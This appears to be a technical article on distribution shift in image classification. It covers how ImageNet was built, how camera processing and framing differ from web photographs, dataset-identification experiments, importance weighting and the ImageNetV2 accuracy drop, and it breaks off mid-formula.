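# Distribution shift between curated image datasets such as ImageNet and real-world camera data

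## How ImageNet pictures were chosen and what a deployed camera records

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture, usually with a probability called its confidence. A detector also marks where each object is. Engineers build both mostly by machine learning. They show a neural network many pictures with the right answers, adjust the network until its answers match, and then score it on pictures they held back. The most widely used collection for this work over the past fifteen years is ImageNet, a database of photographs that researchers at Princeton University gathered from the web and paid people to check.

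Once deployed, a model gets its pictures from a different place, such as a camera on a pole, a phone in an unsteady hand or a camera behind a windscreen. Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The curated pictures are the source data, and the pictures from the deployed camera, or a test set meant to represent them, are the target data. The accuracy gap is accuracy on source test data minus accuracy on target data, so a model that classifies 90% of its source test pictures and 70% of its target pictures correctly has a gap of 20 percentage points.

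With a gap of that size, a photo-search tool returns some wrong holiday pictures, but a camera-guided car can fail to brake for a lorry across the road, and a disease-screening system can miss a patient who then goes home untreated. The score on the source test stays the same, so it can't be used to detect these failures.

### From dictionary to dataset

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words of the same meaning into "synonym sets", or synsets. WordNet arranges these in a tree, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog", and so on up to "mammal". In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) aimed to fill most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each.

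The ImageNet team sent each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. A poster from the project, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr. The engines capped each query at a few hundred to a thousand results, so the team also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per synset. The team worked from an estimate that about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

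Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a definition of the synset and a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, which was accepted only if it won a "convincing majority", and the number of votes needed depended on the class. At least ten people voted on an initial random sample from each synset, and the team used their votes to calculate how likely a picture with a given tally was to be correct. A picture with two yes votes and no opposing votes was 97% likely to be correct for "cat", but only 83% likely for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining candidate until its tally reached a preset confidence threshold. In a check of 80 synsets, an independent group judged 99.7% of the accepted pictures correct.

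The whole database grew to 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 synsets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "ImageNet" usually means a smaller dataset, the classification data from the 2012 round of an annual competition called the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers cut the database down. They chose 1,000 synsets, none of which contains another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class. They removed names that were too obscure, and later also classes such as "New Zealand beach", which has no edge to draw a box around. Each remaining class has between 732 and 1,300 training pictures, exactly 50 validation pictures and exactly 100 test pictures. A whippet and a goldfish therefore count equally in the final score, regardless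 of how often cameras record each one. Web photographs are the right test for the stated purpose, which was to describe photographs for retrieval and automatic annotation.

### What each step lets through

A search engine can return a picture only if somebody took it, kept it and put it online near words that match the query. Most blurred, dark and empty frames therefore drop out before any researcher sees them. Annotators then vote on the remaining pictures, which removes those they cannot agree on. ImageNet measured disagreement with the entropy formula d = −(f log₂ f + (1−f) log₂(1−f)), where f is the share of yes votes. A unanimous picture scores 0, one with eight yes votes out of ten scores 0.72, and one with three out of ten scores 0.88. A stricter vote leaves easier pictures, so the ImageNetV2 team had to account for this when it repeated the collection.

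ImageNet's builders anticipated some of this. They told workers to accept a picture no matter how cluttered the scene was or how much of the object was hidden. They also checked for variety by averaging all the pictures in a synset, reasoning that a varied set would average out to a grey blur. By this test, ImageNet was more varied than Caltech101, an older dataset with little variety. But the test compared two curated datasets, so it cannot show how much either differs from what a camera on a pole records.

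The photographer's influence shows most in where objects appear in the frame. People put the thing they care about in the middle, a habit that *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) calls photographer bias. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (Schauerte and Stiefelhagen, 2015) found that object positions in a standard set of web photographs fit a bell curve around the centre, and singled out surveillance cameras and autonomous robots as unlikely to share the pattern. Objects in ImageNet pictures also tend to be large. In the average ImageNet class the object covers 35.8% of the picture, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, the older competition on which Russakovsky and colleagues modelled theirs. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025), which uses its own size score, puts ImageNet's figure at about half and finds that objects hardly ever appear in the corners.

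They also tested what happens when that changes. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the hole by software, and pasted the object back at different sizes and places. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 76.1% on the ordinary validation pictures. The results with pasted objects were:

| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
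|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| One sixteenth | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Object size reduced accuracy far more than position did, and a strange background caused a large further drop. The method explains some of the drop, since an object shrunk to 56 by 56 pixels loses detail that no training could recover, and a pasted rectangle itself looks odd. But the gap between the two kinds of background at the same object size must come from the surroundings, and a network that relies on surroundings will perform poorly at a site where they are always the same car park.

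The evidence about lighting is more limited. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) asserts that most pictures in common datasets were taken in good light with proper exposure. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) examined the camera settings stored in image files from PASCAL VOC and COCO, another large web collection, and found mostly the automatic sensor settings of ordinary photography. *SNAP* (2025) reports that settings in ImageNet also cluster around standard values, with long, thin tails of unusual settings, and that most of the pictures are more than a decade old. These findings cover only files that still carry their settings, which were 31% of the files in the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC.

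Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the original workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, without seeing the other 999. When the team had new annotators review 10,000 validation pictures, more than a fifth contained objects from two or more classes. In nearly a third of those, most annotators chose a main object that differed from ImageNet's label. For example, ImageNet may label a photograph of a soldier in a spiked helmet "pickelhaube" when most people would say "military uniform". Networks still give ImageNet's label for such pictures much more often than they would by choosing randomly among the objects, so they have probably learned some patterns specific to the dataset as well as what the objects look like.

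### From the lens to the file

ImageNet mixes photographs from thousands of cameras, and people discarded the failed shots. A deployed system has one camera, or a few of the same model, and sends every frame to the network. Whatever a deployed camera does to light, some camera used for ImageNet also did. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) gives the most complete account of how a camera turns light into an image.

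The lens delivers less light to the edges of the sensor than to the centre. The camera later multiplies the edge values to compensate, which also amplifies their noise. Rain or dirt on the glass affects the image before any of this processing.

**Exposure.** Aperture is the width of the lens opening, shutter speed is the time the sensor collects light, and ISO is the gain the camera then applies to the signal. With auto exposure, the camera sets all three. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which introduced the ImageNet-ES dataset, measured how these settings affect classifiers and describes the drawbacks of each. A slow shutter brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves. A car crossing the view at 50 km/h travels 28 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second. A wide aperture lets in more light but narrows the range of distances in focus. Most phones have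 a fixed aperture, so they can adjust only the shutter speed and gain.

Some sensor noise comes from light itself, which arrives as separate photons whose number varies by about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons is off by about 1%, and one that collects 100 is off by about 10%. Heat and the electronics add more noise. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) explains that raising the ISO does not help, because the gain multiplies signal and noise alike. Each pixel can also hold only a limited amount of charge, and once it is full, it records no further light.

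The **image signal processor** is the hardware and software that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. Each pixel on a normal sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the processor has to estimate the other two colours, or two thirds of all colour values, from neighbouring pixels. It then divides out the tint of the light (white balance), adjusts the colours to look pleasing, compresses the brightness range, and smooths away noise. A raw reading may have 16,384 brightness levels and the finished picture 256, so on average 64 raw levels are merged into one. Manufacturers tune all these steps for human eyes, and Delbracio and colleagues mention that some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

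Some engineers prefer to skip the camera's image processor and run detectors on raw sensor data. *FreqAdapt* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that raw data keep detail that matters in low light and bad weather. But *RAWild* (2026) notes that images of the same scene from two different sensors differ much more in raw form than after processing. A detector that uses raw data therefore gets more detail but faces a larger shift between camera models.

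The camera usually saves a JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space. The network's software then has to decode the file, and *SysNoise* (2023) found that accuracy drops when the deployed system uses a different JPEG decoder from the one used in training. The paper also lists differences in resizing and colour conversion as problems.

The usual preprocessing for ImageNet networks, as *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) describes it, shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. This suits a centred subject. On a 1920 by 1080 frame from a security camera, it discards 57% of the view and reduces a person 100 pixels tall to 24 pixels, if the crop includes them at all.

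Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, tested how much the later steps matter when everything else is fixed. They mounted five phones in a dark room, photographed the same pictures on a screen with each, and ran one small network, MobileNetV2, on the results. Accuracy differed little between phones, at 59% to 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures the network classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly. When they started from the same raw files, changing only the JPEG quality produced such a disagreement on 7.6% of the pictures, changing the file format on 9.66%, and changing the raw-conversion software, which stood in for the image signal processor, on 14.11%. The evidence is narrow because the test used only five classes and photographs of a screen, and a larger network might well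 be more consistent. Still, the comparison shows that a network can be equally accurate on photographs from two cameras and fail on different pictures.

### What nobody selects

A deployed camera records without a photographer to choose the viewpoint, moment or framing. Its viewpoint depends on where it can be mounted, such as high on a wall or low on a bumper, and people rarely photograph a dog from those angles. It records at night, into the setting sun, and in fog and sleet. Objects can be cut off by the edge of the frame as they enter or leave.

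Many frames from a deployed camera contain nothing of interest. Every picture in the ImageNet competition set has one of 1,000 labels, and a network trained on it in the usual way must divide its confidence among those labels even when the frame shows an empty road. Any empty frame can therefore cause a false alarm unless the engineers add a "nothing here" class or a rule for withholding a prediction. Class frequencies also depend on where the camera is. One class may make up nine tenths of the pictures, while the most important one, such as a child in the road or an early tumour, may appear once in many thousands.

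### Kinds of shift

Let x stand for a picture and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that picture together with that label. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between source and target. It can be split into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The top line amounts to sampling a picture and then labeling it, while the bottom line amounts to sampling a class and then a picture of that class.

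In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not, so the pictures change while the correct label for any given picture stays the same. Fog is the usual example, since a pale, washed-out lorry is still a lorry. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, so the classes come in different proportions while the pictures within each class look as they did before.

A change in what a label means is a change in P(y | x). For example, the same photograph of the soldier with the helmet is "pickelhaube" under one labelling procedure and "military uniform" under another. If only the labelling rule changes, the target pictures look exactly like the source pictures, so unlabelled camera data can't reveal the change. To detect it, somebody has to label some of the target data by the local rule.

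Real sites seldom show covariate shift or label shift alone. At nightfall, for example, the images get darker and different subjects pass the camera. An empty frame fits neither type of shift if the model has no label for it.

### A worked example of label shift

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the pictures of class A and 60% of those of class B. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each class occurs. On a balanced test, that is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. At a site where B makes up 90% of the pictures, it is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%. Accuracy is 14 points lower, even though the model and the look of each class are unchanged. At a site with 90% A, the classifier would score 91.5% and seem to have improved.

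A program that always answered "B" would be 90% accurate at the first site but miss every A, so overall accuracy can be misleading.

Pure label shift is easy to correct if someone knows the class frequencies at the site. The correction multiplies the model's confidence in each class by that class's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model trained on balanced data might give a picture 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At a site where 10% of pictures are A and 90% are B, A's share becomes 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 and B's becomes 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72. After rescaling, B leads with 86%. The correction works only as well as the confidences themselves, and it won't fix errors the model makes with high confidence.

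### Shift and information loss

Better training data or an adaptation method may repair a shift, because the picture still contains the information needed to answer and the model only has to learn to find it. With information loss, the recorded picture no longer contains that information, so no model could recover the answer from it.

Suppose low sun hits a speed-limit sign and saturates every pixel on its face. A sign for 30 and a sign for 50 then produce the same white disc, and if the two are equally common on that road, any model will be right half the time at best. In general, a classifier's accuracy on a picture x cannot exceed the largest value of P(y | x), the probability of label y given that picture, so its accuracy over all the target pictures cannot exceed the average of that value. A model can guess from context, such as the fact that motorways rarely have a limit of 30, but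 P(y | x) already takes that context into account.

Information loss has to be prevented before the camera saves the file, by using a shorter exposure for the sign, a longer one for the dark verge, a bigger lens or a different sensor. Phones merge several frames into one, and for a still scene, averaging four equal exposures halves the noise. The central crop is easier to fix because the camera's file still contains the edges, so an engineer can stop cropping them out.

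It is often hard to tell whether a failure comes from information loss or distribution shift. A frame taken with a tenth of the light loses information to noise, and it is also unlike anything in the training set. Cidon and colleagues cut the disagreement between phones by up to about 75% with further training on noisy or varied versions of the pictures. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from shift, although a network can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A better test is to train on plenty of correctly labelled pictures from the target camera. Information loss can account for at most the error that remains.

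## Can a classifier tell which dataset a picture came from?

If search engines, annotators and photographers each bias a dataset in consistent ways, a program should be able to recognise the dataset from a single picture. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, in an experiment they called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple linear classifier to identify the source of pictures from twelve datasets, including ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and Caltech101, using 1,000 random training pictures from each. The classifier was right 39% of the time on 300 new pictures per dataset, compared with 8% for guessing. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

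Part of that score is unsurprising, because some of the datasets consisted of street scenes and others of single objects. So the pair repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets. The classifier scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of the cars in LabelMe, a collection of everyday scenes.

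### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Torralba and Efros then measured how much these differences hurt a classifier's performance. For each of six datasets, they trained a classifier to find pictures containing a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without. They then tested each classifier on all six datasets. The scores below are average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about 5 on these tests.

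| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet | Caltech101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 |
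| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** |

On average, a classifier scored 53.4 on its own dataset and 27.5 on the others. The columns give a fairer comparison than the rows because every score in a column comes from the same test. In the ImageNet column, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 and the other five averaged 29.4. Rows mix tests of different difficulty. For example, in the same experiment with people instead of cars, the ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 76.7 on Caltech101, whose test pictures are easy.

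One exception is in the PASCAL VOC column, where the classifier trained on ImageNet did slightly better than the one trained on PASCAL VOC itself, although the game had shown that cars from the two datasets look different.

The pair also estimated how much a training example from one dataset is worth when the detector is tested on another. For a car detector tested on PASCAL VOC, one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC example. Raising the score of a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL VOC examples by about ten points would take roughly 50,000 LabelMe examples.

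"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" attributes the differences between datasets to four kinds of bias. Selection bias comes from where the pictures were found, and capture bias from how people take them (nearly every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right). Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing. Negative set bias concerns the pictures that do not contain the object, called negatives. Adding other datasets' car-free pictures to the test lowered the SUN09 detector's score from 67.6 to 53.8, but did not lower the score of the ImageNet detector, which was trained on more varied negatives. A deployed camera produces mostly negatives, so negative set bias probably matters more in use than it did in the competitions of the time.

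In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) made an early attempt to remedy dataset bias. They trained one set of weights shared by all the datasets, plus a separate correction for each.

### Bigger datasets, higher scores

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger datasets, hoping that size and variety would remove the bias. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three of them. YFCC has 100 million pictures from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from across the web, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A modern network trained on a million pictures from each correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three datasets from a pool of six. Even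 a network with 7,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, reached 72.4%.

The network found patterns that hold across each dataset, rather than simply memorising its training pictures. Its score on held-out pictures is evidence of this, and Liu and He added a control. They drew three random samples from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell the samples apart. It memorised up to 10,000 pictures per sample but failed to learn 100,000, and it never beat guessing on new pictures. With the real datasets, held-out accuracy improved when the network had more training pictures, and also when those pictures were randomly cropped and distorted, which makes memorising harder.

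People find the same task hard. Twenty machine-learning researchers each sorted 100 pictures, with no time limit and with labelled examples to browse. They averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two got more than half right. Those who worked in computer vision did no better than the rest.

### What gives a picture away

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the clues by converting the pictures from the same three datasets into versions that kept only some of the information, such as outlines or captions, and training a new network on each. Their baseline accuracy was a little lower than Liu and He's because they trained for less time.

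| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Pictures compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map of what each pixel shows (wall, sky and so on) | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a language model | 63.8% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
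| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

These figures can't be added up or ranked as shares of the bias, because the same clue can survive in several versions. A beach affects the outlines, the caption and the average colour. The captions are the most telling result, because they contain no pixels and a classifier can still use them to identify the dataset nearly twice as often as by guessing. Zeng and colleagues found many outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC, and many products and digital graphics on clean backgrounds in DataComp. They suggest that DataComp's makers introduced some of this by keeping web pictures that resembled ImageNet's.

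Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute how much of the classifier's accuracy reflects the content of the pictures. The three datasets contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves slight differences in sharpness and texture. To rule out such traces, Liu and He had blurred the pictures, recoloured them and added noise, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. But these treatments may not erase the marks of resizing.

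To test whether networks use picture size to tell datasets apart, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 textures with no objects in them at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three networks trained on the real datasets each assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size common in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. This is good evidence that they use picture size.

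Two of their other tests are harder to interpret. When they shrank every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%, but shrinking removes real detail as well as traces. They also trained networks only on the difference between each picture and a copy resized to 224 pixels and back, and accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. These difference pictures still show the edges of objects, and Zeng and colleagues had reached 73% accuracy with outlines alone.

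Saleknia and Sabokrou described each picture with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and used a clustering program to sort the pictures into three groups without knowing their sources. They found that the groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the pictures and concluded that the difference in content is small. This probably understates the difference, because clustering groups pictures by whatever varies most among them, such as people against landscapes, and datasets that mix the same subjects in different proportions will overlap in every group. The captions suggest a larger difference in content, with traces of image size and processing also raising the classifier's accuracy. In medical pictures, those traces may matter more than content. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify the source of chest X-rays and attributed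 the result mainly to pixel brightness and texture, with anatomy largely irrelevant.

### Turning the game into a measurement

Torralba and Efros pointed out that nobody can measure a dataset's bias relative to the visual world, because the world would first have to be made into a dataset. A single deployed camera is easier to sample. An engineer can collect equal numbers of pictures from the dataset and the camera, train a classifier to separate them, and test it on held-out pictures from both. The camera pictures need no class labels.

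Accuracy above chance shows that a shift exists. On 500 held-back pictures from each dataset, guessing would average 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so 55% would be very unlikely by luck. The test is sensitive enough to distinguish ImageNet's validation set from ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to repeat the original procedure. A network that Liu and He trained on 8,000 pictures from each set told them apart with 81.8% accuracy.

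With a fixed camera, the classifier will usually score close to 100%, because the same background appears in every frame. Neighbouring video frames are near-copies, so the engineer should hold back whole days of footage for testing rather than random frames. A score near 50% is weak evidence that the datasets are alike, since a better classifier or more pictures might still reveal a difference.

The classifier's output for each picture can also be used to correct for the shift. Let s(x) be the probability of picture x in the source and t(x) its probability in the target. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both and its probabilities are accurate, its output p, the probability that x came from the target, is

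p = t(x) / (s(x) + t(x))

Dividing p by 1 − p gives t(x) / s(x), which is how many times more common the picture is in the target than in the source. This ratio is the picture's importance weight, w(x). A picture with p = 0.8 has a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Let c(x) be the probability that the model classifies picture x correctly. Under covariate shift, c(x) is the same in both places, so

target accuracy = Σ t(x) · c(x) = Σ s(x) · w(x) · c(x)

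The right-hand side is a weighted average over source pictures, which already have labels. Suppose the source test has few dusk pictures and the deployed camera records many:

| | Share of source | Share of target | p | Weight | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Dusk | 10% | 40% | 0.8 | 4 | 60% |

The ordinary test score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. With the weights it becomes 0.9 × 0.67 × 90% + 0.1 × 4 × 60% = 78%, which is the accuracy the model will have on the deployed camera. The correction makes the estimate noisier, because the dusk pictures are 10% of the test but now carry 40% of the weight. For a test of 1,000 pictures, the usual formula for the effective number of pictures, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 500.

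During training, the engineer multiplies each picture's error by its weight, so a mistake on a dusk picture counts six times as much as one on a daytime picture. This helps a small model that can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of another, but it may change little in a large network that can classify every training picture correctly.

### Where the weights fail

Weighting can only change how much each picture in the source counts, so it can't correct for kinds of pictures the source lacks. Suppose 60% of the camera's pictures are taken by day and 40% at night, and the source has no night pictures. Calculating the weight for a night picture would mean dividing by zero, and there is no source picture to apply it to. The day pictures all get the same weight, so the corrected estimate is 90%, the model's accuracy by day. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if the model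 gets every night picture wrong, to 94%, if it gets them all right. Weighted training has the same limitation.

The weights become unreliable even before the overlap disappears. A source picture with p = 0.99 has a weight of 99, and one with p = 0.995 has a weight of 199, so an error of just 0.005 in p can roughly double that picture's influence.

A classifier can also tell datasets apart by traces of processing that have nothing to do with what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp pictures with software that sharpens detail, then trained a network to separate the enlarged copies from the originals. It was 95.4% accurate, though both sets showed the same things. If such a classifier were used to weight source pictures to match a target set, most weights would be close to zero and a few would be very large, even though the content needed no correction. An engineer can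 reduce the problem by first resizing and compressing both sets in the same way, or by giving the classifier a summary of each picture instead of its pixels. Summaries can still reveal the source, however. A linear classifier trained on features from a frozen DINOv2 model was 76.6% accurate.

### When a detectable shift does harm

The enlarged copies show that two sets can be easy to separate even when their content is the same. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether traces of image processing also affect a network's answers. The study covered 47 networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. From those numbers alone, a linear classifier could often predict how strongly a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized. For some networks trained to match pictures with captions, its accuracy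 exceeded 80%.

They then classified ImageNet pictures by looking up the most similar labelled examples. Accuracy was typically only slightly lower when all the examples had been processed differently from the test picture. For some networks, it dropped much further when the examples of the wrong classes, but not those of the right class, had the same compression as the test picture.

Cameras can have the same effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, and had each network search for the matching photograph from the other camera. One network almost always found the match when the wrong candidates also came from the other camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same camera as the query. So a trace is most dangerous when it correlates with the answer. For example, if one depot photographs most of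 the damaged parcels, a network may learn to recognise that depot's camera instead of the damage.

If the best possible classifier separates source from target with accuracy a, then under covariate shift no model's accuracy can differ between the two datasets by more than 2a − 1. At 51% separation accuracy, the gap can be at most 2 points. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the measured 81.8% puts the limit at 63.6 points or more, which rules out very little. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so a low score is less reassuring than the formula suggests.

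A shift between datasets can be serious even when a classifier can barely detect it. If 2% of a camera's frames show something the source dataset never contained, such as a child in the road, and the rest match it perfectly, even the best classifier will be only 51% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

To find out how much accuracy a model has lost to a shift, someone has to label target pictures or use a method that estimates accuracy without labels. Labeling only 400 randomly chosen pictures is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within roughly 4 points either way.

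## ImageNetV2: collecting the test set a second time

For years, researchers compared new networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and often tuned the networks' settings on them. Some of the reported progress might therefore have applied only to those pictures, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). It contains 10,000 pictures, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. If the copy was faithful and there was no overfitting, each network should have scored about the same on both sets.

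### Repeating the recipe

ImageNet's validation pictures, unlike its training pictures, came almost entirely from Flickr, so the team searched only there. They reused the WordNet synonyms as queries and started with photographs from the year after July 2012, when the competition data came out. They didn't start with the original period, though it would have been a closer match, because ImageNet might already have taken the good pictures. The team sorted results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking may itself rely on networks trained on ImageNet, and would then favour pictures that such networks recognise. For classes that ran short, they also searched a second year and used translated queries. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

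Workers on Mechanical Turk then voted on the candidates in grids of 48, following nearly the same instructions as in the original task. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's **selection frequency** is the share of workers who accept a given label for it, so a picture that 7 out of 10 workers tick as a "throne" has a selection frequency of 0.7. The team also mixed original validation pictures into every grid so that the same workers would judge them, and the average selection frequency of these pictures was 0.71.

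ImageNet's publications don't give the agreement threshold for each class, and the team couldn't rehire the workers from 2010 to 2012, so they matched the results of the original vote instead. For each class, they sorted the original pictures into five bins by selection frequency and drew new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. They matched each class separately because agreement varied by class. Workers agreed about African elephants but often ticked fingernails for "nail", which in ImageNet means the metal fastener.

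Finally, the researchers compared every chosen picture with original ImageNet pictures of the same class, and replaced errors and near-duplicates over 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues. The team ran no networks on the pictures until the review was finished. Later tests on the intermediate versions showed that the review had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points. The review therefore can't have caused the drop in accuracy on the new test set.

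### The drop, and how much the vote matters

Most networks lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new test set. PNASNet, the best on the original test, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain drops this large, because the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is about 1 point either way. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most likely, fell from 96% to 90% for the best network of 2018. That drop equals about five years of progress, since the winners of the 2013 and 2014 competitions scored 89% and 93% on the original data.

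The team also drew two other test sets from the same candidates, with stricter demands on the vote:

| Version | How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same proportions as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

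"ImageNetV2" on its own normally means MatchedFrequency. The researchers checked the labels in all three versions, which all have a higher measured selection frequency than the original. Yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions, so the number of votes a picture needs can change a score as much as years of work on network design. The best and worst convolutional networks in the study are also about 14 points apart, if AlexNet (2012) and a few small networks of similar accuracy are excluded.

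Selection frequency matters just as much within a single test set. Networks scored about 20 points lower on ImageNetV2 pictures that only 40% to 60% of workers had accepted than on ImageNetV2 as a whole. The corresponding drop on the original validation set was 10 to 15 points.

### Overfitting or harder pictures?

If networks had adapted to the old test pictures, the newest ones should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The networks kept nearly the same order on the new test, and their scores followed a straight line:

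new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A network that was 10 points better on the original test was therefore about 11 points better on the new one. This is good evidence that progress on the original test was not an illusion created by overfitting. It does not rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy on the new test by the same number of points, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged.

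The team also retrained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of the original training pictures and adding the validation pictures to the training data. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on the held-out pictures, compared with 92.5% on the usual validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. Other pictures from the first collection were therefore no harder than the validation pictures, so the drop on ImageNetV2 most likely arose in the second collection.

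The team did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and found drops of 3 to 15 points. Ordinary ResNets lost about 8 points, yet a network trained to distinguish the old test pictures from the new ones was at best 53.1% accurate, barely better than guessing. These results are compatible because, by the 2a − 1 limit for covariate shift, a shift can lower accuracy by as much as 8 points when the best possible classifier separates the two sets with only 54% accuracy.

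The CIFAR-10 losses do not seem to come from a loss of information in the new images either. Nine graduate students labelled the images from both sets on which networks did worst, and on average they scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the new ones. The study was small, but later work cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) also found that people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

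### Why the scores form a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how harder pictures could produce this pattern. Each picture has a difficulty and each network has a skill, s. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

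accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

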